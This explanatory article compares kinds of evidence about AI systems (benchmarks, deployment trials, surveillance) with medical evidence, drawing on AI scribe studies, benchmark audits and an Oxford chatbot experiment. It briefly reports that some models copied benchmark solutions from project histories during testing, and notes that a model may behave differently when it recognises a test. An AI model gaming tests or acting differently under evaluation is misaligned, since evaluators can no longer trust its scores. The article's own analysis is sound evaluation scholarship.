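# Evidence standards for AI systems: benchmarks, deployment studies and post-deployment surveillance

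## What kinds of evidence about AI systems are there, and why compare them with medicine?

Evidence about an artificial intelligence (AI) system is anything that helps people judge what the system does or the effects of using it. Developers and researchers run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare systems under the same conditions. They also simulate use before release. In deployment studies, real people use a system in a real or realistic setting. These studies range from a single pilot to a randomised trial. After release, developers and researchers collect reports of incidents, and some organisations also practise post-deployment surveillance, the continuing collection and analysis of data on a system's behaviour and effects.

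The kind of evidence someone needs depends on what they want to claim. According to the UK AI Security Institute, members of an international network of government AI institutes agree that evaluators should specify what they are evaluating for before they start. Ambient AI scribes are a useful example because researchers have studied them in several ways. They record the conversation between a doctor and a patient and draft a note for the medical record, which the doctor then edits and approves. Someone might claim that scribes can write accurate notes, that they make mistakes in a certain share of notes, that they save doctors time, or that they have reduced the number of people employed to type up medical notes. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the other three.

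### Four claims about AI scribes

A capability claim is a claim that a system can do something under stated conditions, such as that an AI scribe can write an accurate note. Testing it requires fixing the conditions and marking the output. Asgari and colleagues did this on a large scale, in work that *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises. Clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences of machine-written clinical notes from 18 experimental set-ups. The hallucination rate (content with no basis in the original data) was 1.47%, and the omission rate was 3.45%. The researchers judged 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or management. These figures apply to those 18 set-ups and don't measure what happens in a clinic.

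One question about any test is its construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability or trait that its users say it measures. *Beyond human ears* points out that some researchers count only factual inaccuracies as hallucinations, while others also count omissions and clinical inconsistencies. Two published "hallucination rates" may therefore measure different things.

A behaviour-rate claim is about how often a system does something in real use. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) followed 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis, who used an AI scribe to produce 7,545 notes over two months in 2024. The doctors rated 356 of the drafts. They found hallucinations in 41 (11.5%), omissions in 64 (18%), and, in 19 (5.3%), an error that posed a serious or imminent risk if left uncorrected. One draft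 contained an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had never proposed.

Such a rate depends on its denominator, the number of uses or users checked for the events. Dividing the 41 hallucinated drafts by the 356 that doctors checked gives a rate of 11.5%. Dividing by all 7,545 gives 0.5%, but this counts the 7,189 drafts that nobody rated as free of hallucinations. The unit also matters, because Asgari's 1.47% is a rate per sentence and the Davis figure is a rate per note. If every sentence had an independent 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, a note of n sentences would contain at least one with probability 1 − 0.9853ⁿ, which is about 11% for eight sentences and 26% for twenty. So we can't tell from the two percentages alone whether the Davis scribe is better or worse than the software in Asgari's test.

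The Davis number has other weaknesses too. The doctors were volunteers and early adopters who rated their own notes, and most rated fewer than the 20 drafts the project team requested. The number also describes drafts before any correction. Among the 960 notes for which the vendor supplied editing data, doctors left 14.9% entirely unedited.

An effect claim is a claim that using a system changes an outcome for its users or the people they serve, compared with not using it. One example is the claim that a scribe saves doctors time. Nobody can watch the same doctor see the same patients both with and without the scribe, so the standard method is randomisation. Researchers decide by chance who gets the system, so that the groups differ at the start only by luck. Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomised 238 doctors in 14 specialties to one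 of two scribes, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or to their usual way of working. Over two months, time spent writing notes fell 9.5% more in the Nabla group than in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from 1.8% to 17.2%. It fell 1.7% more in the DAX group than in the control group, but the interval ran from a 9.4% fall to a 5.9% rise, so DAX may well have had no effect. The trial measured the effect of giving doctors a scribe. This may be smaller than the effect of using one at every visit, since doctors used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits and DAX in 33.5%.

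Without randomisation, researchers have to worry about confounding, which distorts results when something else affects both who uses a system and the outcome. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) studied an emergency department where doctors chose at each visit whether to use the scribe. If they tended to use it for simple complaints, the scribe visits would show less documentation time even if the software were useless. Preiksaitis and colleagues adjusted for characteristics of doctors and patients, which helps, but adjustment can account only for factors that someone recorded. Large studies can have the same problem. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* reports a comparison of more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians, about 36 times as many people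 as in the randomised trial, but the two groups may still have differed from the start.

Time spent on notes is also a surrogate outcome, a measure that stands in for what people care about, which here is the strain on doctors and the care patients receive. It does not seem to be a very good surrogate. Doctors given DAX saved no measurable time, yet their reported task load fell by 39.9 points on a 400-point scale relative to the control group. Perhaps the scribe helps them in ways other than saving time, or perhaps they gave more positive answers because they knew they had been picked to receive it. Rebecca Mishuris of Mass General Brigham thought the time savings there were too small to fully explain the changes in burnout.

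External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other people, places, times or versions of a system. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* describes a randomised trial whose researchers caution that one academic medical centre and a short period may not represent other practices. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, pooled studies of scribes and burnout and calculated 95% prediction intervals, which estimate where the result of a new study in a new setting would fall. The intervals included the possibility of no effect.

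The remaining claim, about the occupation, is a population claim, which means it claims that the spread of AI has changed an outcome across a whole society, workforce or market. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Medical Transcriptionists*, counts about 42,000 jobs in 2025 and projects 40,200 in 2035, a decline of 4%, compared with 3% growth for all occupations. It attributes the decline to speech recognition and language processing, which let doctors document visits as they happen and let fewer transcriptionists do more work. But the decline is a forecast. Showing that AI scribes have already shrunk the occupation would require past employment figures and a defensible estimate of what employment would have been without the scribes, taking into account older dictation software and every other cause. The count may also mix people who type from recordings with people who take notes in the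 consulting room, because O*NET OnLine's *Medical Transcriptionists* lists "Medical Scribe" among the occupation's job titles.

### How medicine orders its evidence

People who evaluate AI keep turning to medicine mainly because it has dealt with the same four kinds of claim for decades and has separate institutions and study designs for them. Afshar, one of the researchers behind a second randomised trial of AI scribes, with 66 clinicians, argues in UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* that a promising AI tool needs a clinical trial just as a promising drug does.

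In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that AI evaluators should adopt three practices from the evaluation of drugs, cars and aircraft: measuring what matters in real use, refining the measures over time, and building institutions to do the work. As evidence that the first was missing, they report that by December 2023 fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI considered how people interact with the system.

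The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs companies may sell in the United States. Its *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, sets out the sequence of research before approval, and its *Step 5* covers what happens afterward.

| Step | People | Usual length | What it is for | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work | None | Varies | Basic questions about safety | Not stated |
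| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | How much of the drug a body tolerates; immediate side effects | About 70% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | More safety data; the design of Phase 3 | About 33% |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Whether the drug benefits a specific group of patients; most of the safety data | 25–30% |
| After approval | Several thousand in Phase 4 trials, and everyone who takes the drug | As long as the drug is on sale | Harms that the trials missed | Does not apply |

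The shares in the last column show why medical researchers don't treat an early success as proof. Multiplied together, they mean that only six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter Phase 1 get through Phase 3, even though all hundred looked good enough in the laboratory to try on people. A Phase 2 trial is usually too small to show whether a drug works, so establishing that takes a Phase 3 trial, in which researchers compare outcomes in hundreds or thousands of patients.

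A side effect that strikes one patient in 10,000 has only about a 26% chance of appearing at all among 3,000 participants in a Phase 3 trial, and trials also end before slow harms appear. FDA therefore keeps monitoring products after approval. Part of this monitoring is passive and relies on reports of problems from manufacturers, health professionals and patients. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Reports to a US database of adverse events helped to reveal it, and health authorities then issued a warning and changed the dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. Such reports don't show how many people received the product. Through its Sentinel Initiative, FDA also attempts active surveillance, using very large databases of health records and insurance claims that include patients who had no problems.

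The sequence is less fixed than it looks in a table. For years, FDA usually expected two large controlled trials before approving a drug. In February 2026, Prasad and Makary (2026) announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that FDA would by default accept one such trial plus confirmative evidence, which may be animal models, data on related drugs or evidence from ordinary care. Former senior FDA officials raised concerns about how the agency had developed and announced the policy, as Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*. Since 1992, an accelerated pathway has also allowed approval based on a surrogate outcome that predicts clinical benefit, with a confirmatory trial to follow, as BioSpace explains in *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*.

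### Three layers of evidence, and an unsettled comparison

The most explicit attempt to map AI evidence onto medicine is *Real-World AI Evaluation*, a March 2026 white paper by Schwartz and Waters. It introduces the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), a project based at Virginia State University. Schwartz and Waters complain that executives and agency heads deciding whether to adopt an AI system have little to go on except benchmark scores, and have to guess what those scores mean for their organisations. They sort evidence into three layers.

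Abstract knowledge concerns what a model can do in principle. It comes from benchmarks and similar tests, and Schwartz and Waters compare it to clinical laboratory results. Contextual knowledge concerns what happened in a particular setting. It comes from pilots, audits, user research and incident reports, and its medical counterpart is the case report, a doctor's account of a single patient. Systematic knowledge concerns cumulative effects across many organisations over time. It comes from long-running field studies and monitoring at multiple sites, and Schwartz and Waters compare it to epidemiological surveillance, the tracking of disease across a population.

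They illustrate the layers with a field study of generative AI in a workplace. Researchers who observed the workers found them juggling more tasks, taking on a wider range of work and having more fragmented days, whereas managers who had seen only test results might have expected them to gain free time. This finding is contextual knowledge about one workplace. Knowing whether the same thing happens elsewhere, and to whom, would be systematic knowledge.

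The layers correspond only loosely to the four kinds of claim. Abstract knowledge supports capability claims, while behaviour-rate and population claims need systematic knowledge. Effect claims don't clearly fit any layer. Schwartz and Waters want causal evidence and mention quasi-experimental designs (comparisons that imitate a trial without randomising), but none of their three layers includes randomised trials, which are central to the medical sequence.

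The analogy also shifts within the paper. A few pages before they compare benchmarks to laboratory results, Schwartz and Waters write that "most AI evaluation resembles a clinical trial", with the model as the compound under test in a tightly controlled environment. In that version, AI lacks the stage after the trial. But the FDA defines clinical research as studies in people, and a benchmark has no patients and usually no users. A hospital director who hears "clinical trial" could reasonably suppose that someone has already measured the model's effect on people, when there is only a test score. The laboratory comparison is safer, but even those who propose the analogy have not settled how it maps onto AI evaluation.

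FRAME's plan has two parts, a testing sandbox and a metrics hub. In the sandbox, panels of remote participants, eventually thousands, would work through realistic tasks with commercial AI systems and report what they did, including when they worked around the system or gave up on it. The software would log their steps. Scripted chatbot sessions would run the same scenarios without people, and human raters and a language model would label both sets of records using the same rubrics. The aim is to measure the gap between the scripted and human sessions, which would indicate how much a test without users leaves out. The metrics hub would turn the records into regularly published indicators, such as how often people abandon a tool or how much rework it creates.

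This would be a large deployment study in a realistic setting. It would not be surveillance in the epidemiological sense, because FRAME does not intend to use organisations' internal data. Instead, it would recreate their working conditions with stand-in scenarios and specialised panels, such as panels of credentialed nurses. The nurses would not be caring for real patients during these scenarios, so how well the findings carry over to a ward would need testing.

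FRAME had published no results by late November 2026, when Virginia State University's *FRAME* page described the sandbox and the hub and invited organisations to take part. A smaller layered evaluation has taken place. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe a pilot at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which five organisations submitted seven AI applications. Each scenario, one of them a meal planner, had three levels of testing: tests of the model alone, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make it fail) and field testing, with annotated dialogues and questionnaires for the testers.

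## What does a benchmark score show?

A benchmark score shows how often a system satisfied a scoring rule on one set of tasks, under the settings chosen for the run. People usually want to know something broader, such as whether the system can reason. GSM8K, for example, is a widely used benchmark that is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. It consists of newly written grade-school word problems that seem to require such reasoning, and a model's score is the percentage of problems for which its final answer exactly matches the correct one.

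Running a benchmark is cheap, quick and easy to repeat, which is the main argument for benchmarks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 studies critical of benchmarks, but it also notes that developers can run them throughout a model's development to get frequent signals of progress. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models through 56 benchmarks with about 1,050 hours of processing time on H200 chips, whereas the randomised trial of AI scribes needed 238 doctors to test two products. Every model also faces the same tasks, so a higher score can't come from easier work, as it could if two hospitals each tried a different AI scribe on their own patients.

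By one estimate that Eriksson and colleagues cite, OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on the ARC-AGI benchmark. Scores can matter legally as well as commercially, because the European Union's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

### From a concept to a score

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how researchers build benchmarks for language models. A keyword search and then a language model narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 522. From these, 29 experts selected 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, an expert recorded how the benchmark's creators defined the ability being tested, chose the tasks, scored the answers and justified their claims. Agreement was only moderate on 46 papers that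 two experts coded (0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give), so the review's percentages are approximate. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

Problems can start with how a benchmark defines the ability it measures. About 78% of the papers defined that ability, but nearly half of the definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". GSM8K's creators defined theirs and acknowledged that the difficulty comes from reading comprehension as well as logical reasoning. The problems also require arithmetic, so a model loses the same mark whether it misreads a sentence, reasons badly or miscalculates. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths, but they are more wary of treating it as a measure of logical reasoning.

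A benchmark's tasks also have to represent the ability it is meant to measure. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. For 12%, the creators took all their items from easily available datasets, and for another 27% they took some. AIME, a mathematics exam, illustrates one risk of this. Students sit it without calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, and a model's score wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers.

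Whoever runs the benchmark also chooses the instructions and settings. Desai and colleagues could check 14 of their benchmarks against HELM, an earlier large study that tested three of the same models. HELM's researchers put worked examples in the prompt, which show a model what form the answer should take. Desai's team didn't, and they also used a setting that makes answers more random. The three models ranked in a different order on four benchmarks that require a free-text answer to match a reference exactly, probably because models gave correct answers in a form that the scoring software couldn't match. The team dropped all four benchmarks from their analysis.

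Scoring caused worse problems for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that developers relied on to report progress in coding. Each task is a real problem report from an open-source project. The model writes a fix, which must pass the software tests that accompanied the original human fix. Three experts had reviewed each task before release, but OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports faulty tests or descriptions in at least 59.4% of 138 audited tasks, all of which its o3 model had not solved consistently. In one task, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, but the problem report never mentions that name, so a working fix that uses any other name fails.

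OpenAI audited only tasks that were hard for a model, so the 59.4% rate applies to those tasks, not the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If all 82 were impossible, a flawless programmer would score about 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%, so the benchmark had almost no room left to measure improvement.

The last step in scoring a benchmark is to combine hundreds of marks into one percentage. *MMLU-Pro* was meant to be harder than MMLU, a popular test of knowledge, yet recent models score higher on it than older models did on MMLU. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) uses this case to argue that total scores alone can't show whether models have really improved, the questions have become too easy, or the answers have leaked. It proposes that evaluators publish each item with each model's response, and introduces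 an archive of 10.7 million such responses.

### When the answers leak

Contamination means that a model's training data included test items or their answers. It is hard to avoid when a benchmark draws on public material, as SWE-bench does. To look for it, OpenAI gave its GPT-5 model the details of each SWE-bench Verified task and had it prompt three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original human fix or exact wording from the problem description for some tasks. Google's model reproduced details of one fix, including line numbers, when given only the task's ID.

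GPT-5 already had the answers and could have given them away during the questioning, so OpenAI used a second model to check the strongest cases for leaks. The exercise shows that the three models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many points this added to their scores. One way to estimate the effect is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether scores fall. Researchers did this for GSM8K and found significant drops, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign of contamination.

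OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, where leaks seemed rarer. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that the company later withdrew this advice after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. A separate audit in a forum post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable cases at 15% to 24%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' stored histories. Cleaning the training data wouldn't have prevented this, because the models got the solutions during the test.

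Keeping a benchmark's questions secret helps. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a programme that tests models on datasets their developers can't see (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*). But *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks, meaning that they no longer separated the leading models well, and hiding the test data did not appear to prevent it. This is not very surprising, since a benchmark also saturates when models really get better at what it tests. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) point out in *EvalSafetyGap* that saturation doesn't make a benchmark invalid, but it does weaken the inference from a small gap in scores to a meaningful gap in capability.

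### Do benchmarks of the same ability agree?

Psychologists have long had ways to check the construct validity of tests for traits that nobody can observe directly. A test has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other tests of the same trait, and discriminant validity if they agree less with those of tests of different traits.

Desai and colleagues applied this to their 56 benchmarks. They sorted the benchmarks under 11 concepts, of which four were capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, and seven concerned safety, such as bias and refusal. For each pair of benchmarks they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if both rank the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. They excluded the four benchmarks with formatting problems and another four on which the models barely differed, leaving 48.

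Scores on capability benchmarks correlated with scores on other benchmarks of the same capability. But they often correlated just as strongly with scores on benchmarks of a different capability, so a "reasoning" score and a "knowledge" score may give much the same information about a model. This may be because some models are better at everything, which would produce high correlations even between tests of distinct skills. The analysis doesn't separate that general ability from the specific ones.

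By contrast, many correlations among safety benchmarks for bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content were close to zero or negative, so two bias benchmarks could rank the same two models in opposite orders. Some of these benchmarks may be poor, or "bias" may cover several separate things and each benchmark may measure one of them properly. In either case, a claim that one model is less biased than another needs to specify the kind of bias.

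In a statistical model containing both factors, sharing a score format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When Desai and colleagues instead divided benchmarks into just two groups, those that a language model marks and all the rest, sharing a concept no longer predicted higher agreement.

This sort of check can expose a mislabelled score, as it does for BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that the question can't be answered. A model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype or just reasoning badly. Model rankings on BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23).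 Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

A model can score well on tests of refusal by turning down every request, so researchers created tests of over-refusal, which check whether a model wrongly turns down harmless requests. Cautious models did well on the refusal tests and badly on the over-refusal tests, as they should if both kinds of test work.

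### How precise is a score?

Even a well-made benchmark contains only some of the questions that its creators could have asked. Suppose a model answers 450 of 500 correctly, or 90%. If the 500 are a random sample from a much larger pool, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the score and the one that the whole pool would give, is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) = 0.0134,

or about 1.3 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. That makes it 90% plus or minus 2.6 points, or roughly 87.4% to 92.6%.

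The interval applies to the pool of questions, so someone who cares only about those 500 doesn't need it. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication, sets out methods for both cases. In ExecutiveGov's summary, "benchmark accuracy" is performance on the fixed questions, and "generalized accuracy" is an estimate for the broader population of similar questions. Most capability claims are about the broader population.

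The formula also tends to understate uncertainty, because benchmark creators rarely sample at random. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 17.1% of benchmarks used random sampling, including 7.0% that used no other method. Repeated answers to one question, or several questions about one passage, provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for these calculations, standard errors that allow for repeated answers can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Correcting an error of that size would widen an interval of ±2.6 points to between ±4.4 and ±6.6.

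Now suppose a second model gets 460 of the same 500 questions right, or 92%. If we treat the results as coming from two separate exams, the standard error of the difference is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500 + 0.92 × 0.08 / 500), or 1.8 points. The lead is 2 points, plus or minus 3.5, and could easily be luck. But questions that both models got right, or both got wrong, don't help to tell them apart. A paired comparison looks at the disagreements. If b is the number of questions that only the second model got right, c the number that only the first got right, and n the total, the standard error of the difference is

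√[((b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²) / n].

If the second model correctly answers 12 questions that the first gets wrong, and the first correctly answers 2 that the second gets wrong, the lead is 2 points plus or minus 1.5, and the second model is probably better. If those counts are 30 and 20, the lead is 2 points plus or minus 2.8, and luck is still a reasonable explanation. The published scores would be 90% and 92% in both cases, so a reader needs the item-level results to do this calculation.

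Real models disagree fairly often. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and derived a rule of thumb for runs with one answer per question. For models scoring around 90% on 500 questions, the rule implies about 45 disagreements, close to the inconclusive case above. Many of these disagreements arise because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Averaging over many runs can remove this noise, but not the noise from the choice of questions.

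Wang calculates how large a lead must be to count as statistically significant on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of them, the lead must reach 11 points if the evaluator compares the two averages. Pairing the two models' results on each question lowers this to 8 points, and combining pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. Only 16% of the benchmark papers reviewed by Bean and colleagues used any uncertainty estimate or statistical test to compare results. When *evalci* reanalysed one public comparison of models, a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant.

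### Right once, or right every time

Averaging over runs makes a score more precise, but it hides whether a model gets the same task right each time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark at Google to measure this consistency. It has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. The team ran every question six times on each of 18 models. They used the results to estimate a model's chance of getting 16 answers in a row right, four for each question in a family.

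The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when all 16 answers to a question had to be right, and each scored 100% when one right answer out of 16 was enough. Small differences between models grew on the strictest measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points when all 16 answers had to be right. Kelly and colleagues treat this as the gap between what models can do and what they do reliably. The strictest figure is more useful for someone building an automated process.

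However, part of the gap is better described as inability. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were random, a single-try score of 97.8% would give 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%, on the stricter measure, but the model scored 92.4%. Its chance of solving a question at least once in four tries was 97.9%, barely higher than on one try. So it solved most questions every time and, it seems, had about 11 that it almost never solved. Requiring only one right answer in a family of four different questions is a very lenient test of capability, and it hides those 11. Across all the models, roughly half the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six runs and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

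These figures don't measure how often models behave a certain way in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of a panel of models had failed it, so the exam overrepresents known weak spots, above all in vision, which accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The figures also don't show that people are more consistent than models. Volunteers or staff who tried the original questions without tools got 90.8% right, less than the best models scored across the whole exam, and nobody tested these people on the variants or on repeated tries.

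The results also depended on how long the models could reason before answering. When Google's team raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its score on the stricter measure rose from 55.1% to 97.5% for mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% for vision. A capability claim based on this benchmark needs to state the reasoning effort used.

### The three questions asked of a medical test

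Schwartz and Waters liken benchmarks to clinical laboratory results. Researchers judge a laboratory test by whether it measures the substance accurately, whether the result tracks the disease, and whether using the test helps patients. A test can do well on one of these and badly on the next. For example, laboratories can measure prostate-specific antigen in blood accurately, but its level rises in men with a benign enlarged prostate as well as in men with prostate cancer, and researchers needed large trials to find out whether screening men for it prevented deaths.

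A benchmark has to measure the share of correct answers accurately, just as a chemical test has to measure a substance accurately. Its scoring has to accept correct answers and reject wrong ones, and a repeat run should give about the same result. Benchmark reports usually address accuracy better than other questions about a score, since they describe the items and the scoring rule, but most omit the margin of error. OpenAI published evidence that SWE-bench Verified's tests were rejecting working code only after the benchmark had been in use for eighteen months.

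A valid benchmark tracks the ability it is meant to measure, or performance in the work that people want done, as a valid blood test tracks a disease. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of papers offered some evidence of construct validity, though this could be as little as noting that the tasks came from real work. Only 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, the closest equivalent to checking a blood test against patients' diagnoses.

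The check is also harder for AI than for medicine. A biopsy can usually settle whether a patient has cancer, but reasoning has no agreed reference examination, so Desai and colleagues had to compare benchmarks with one another. Unlike a cholesterol reading, a model's score can also rise because its developer trained it on the answers, and its behaviour can change because it recognises a test.

Benchmark reports almost never show whether using the benchmark helps anyone. To find out, researchers would have to compare organisations that chose a system by its score with organisations that chose some other way, and follow the people who used or depended on the systems. A hospital that buys the higher-scoring of two AI scribes knows which one wrote better notes from the test recordings, but it would need a deployment study to learn whether its doctors save any time.

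## Does a high benchmark score predict results in use?

A high benchmark score often doesn't predict good results in use, at least when people have to work with the system. Benchmarks usually leave out what people choose to ask and what they do with the answer, and either can lead to poor results despite a high score. Scores seem to predict results better when a system does a well-defined job by itself, though there is less evidence for this.

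Some of the most detailed evidence comes from a randomised experiment on medical advice run from the University of Oxford. Bean, Payne and colleagues published it in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. (LLMs, or large language models, are the technology behind chatbots.) In 2024 they recruited 1,298 UK adults through an online panel and gave each up to two of ten written scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and name every medical condition they thought relevant.

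Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider. A participant's answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the combined list.

The team randomised participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally used at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups supplied 600 responses. The team also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

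When tested alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They did about as well as the control group at choosing a course of action but worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of model users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If 34.5% of model users had named one, that ratio would imply a rate of about 48% in the control group.

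The famous gap of about 60 points is therefore only for naming conditions. For choosing a course of action, which probably matters more to a patient's safety, the gap was only about 13 points, and for Llama 3 the difference between the model and its users could have been due to chance. Nobody did well on that question, where guessing would give 20%, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

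The scoring may also have widened the gap in identifying conditions. An answer needed only one matching condition to count as correct, so longer lists were more likely to succeed, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average.

### What went wrong in the conversations

In the transcripts, GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%, all well below what the models achieved alone. The success rate then roughly halved between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

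To understand the first loss, the researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One participant whose scenario described gallstones never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

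The models also made mistakes. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case. Another gave a user part of an American phone number and, in the same conversation, recommended Australia's emergency line. In the most alarming example, two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, but only the second participant had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, so missing information may explain part of the difference. Still, the first participant's symptoms were already worrying, since the doctors' list for a case like this included meningitis.

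The second loss happened when participants chose from the model's suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so their choices were only slightly more accurate than the full set of suggestions. One participant justified a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others used the models well, and some redirected the conversation after the model had misinterpreted their symptoms.

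### Would a cheaper test have given a warning?

The Oxford team tested two possible predictors of how well people would do with a model. The first was MedQA, a popular benchmark made from medical licensing exams. They picked out 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's score with the results of the people who had used it. The models mostly cleared the 60% pass mark, but their scores had little relation to how participants did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% while its users' success rate was below 20%. Some of this mismatch may be noise, because a few scenarios had very few matching questions (tinnitus had six).

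The second was a simulation in which GPT-4o played the patient and asked one of the three models for help. In 300 such conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. They also behaved too uniformly. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

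The simulation also didn't help identify which scenarios people would find hard. A fitted line with a slope of 1 would mean that real success rose by one point for every extra point in the simulation. For naming conditions, the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01. Each line was fitted to only ten scenarios, so a modest relationship is still possible, but a developer who relied on the simulation would have expected much better results than people got.

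### How far the Oxford result reaches

All three models date from 2024 or earlier and are well out of date, so 34% isn't an estimate for someone who asks a chatbot about a headache today. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but thought it unclear whether their users would do better too. More medical knowledge could do little to help users name conditions, because the models already named them 95% of the time when working alone. A model that asked about missing symptoms, as a doctor does, and made its main suggestion clearer might help much more. Better medical judgement could still help users choose a course of action, which the models got right only 56% of the time.

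The participants also weren't ill. The team paid them £2.25 each to act out a scenario, and someone in real pain might try harder, or panic. But participants had a written description of their symptoms, which real patients don't, so it's hard to tell which way the acting biased the result. The scenarios covered common conditions, and the comparison between chatbots and a search engine may come out differently for rare diseases.

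Web search is the right comparison for measuring the effect of offering people a chatbot, because most of them would otherwise search the web. Another complaint is that being able to search gave the control group help. This does mean the experiment can't show that the chatbots were useless, since both groups may have done better than people with no help. The experiment also measured decisions on paper, and only a trial with patients could measure effects on health.

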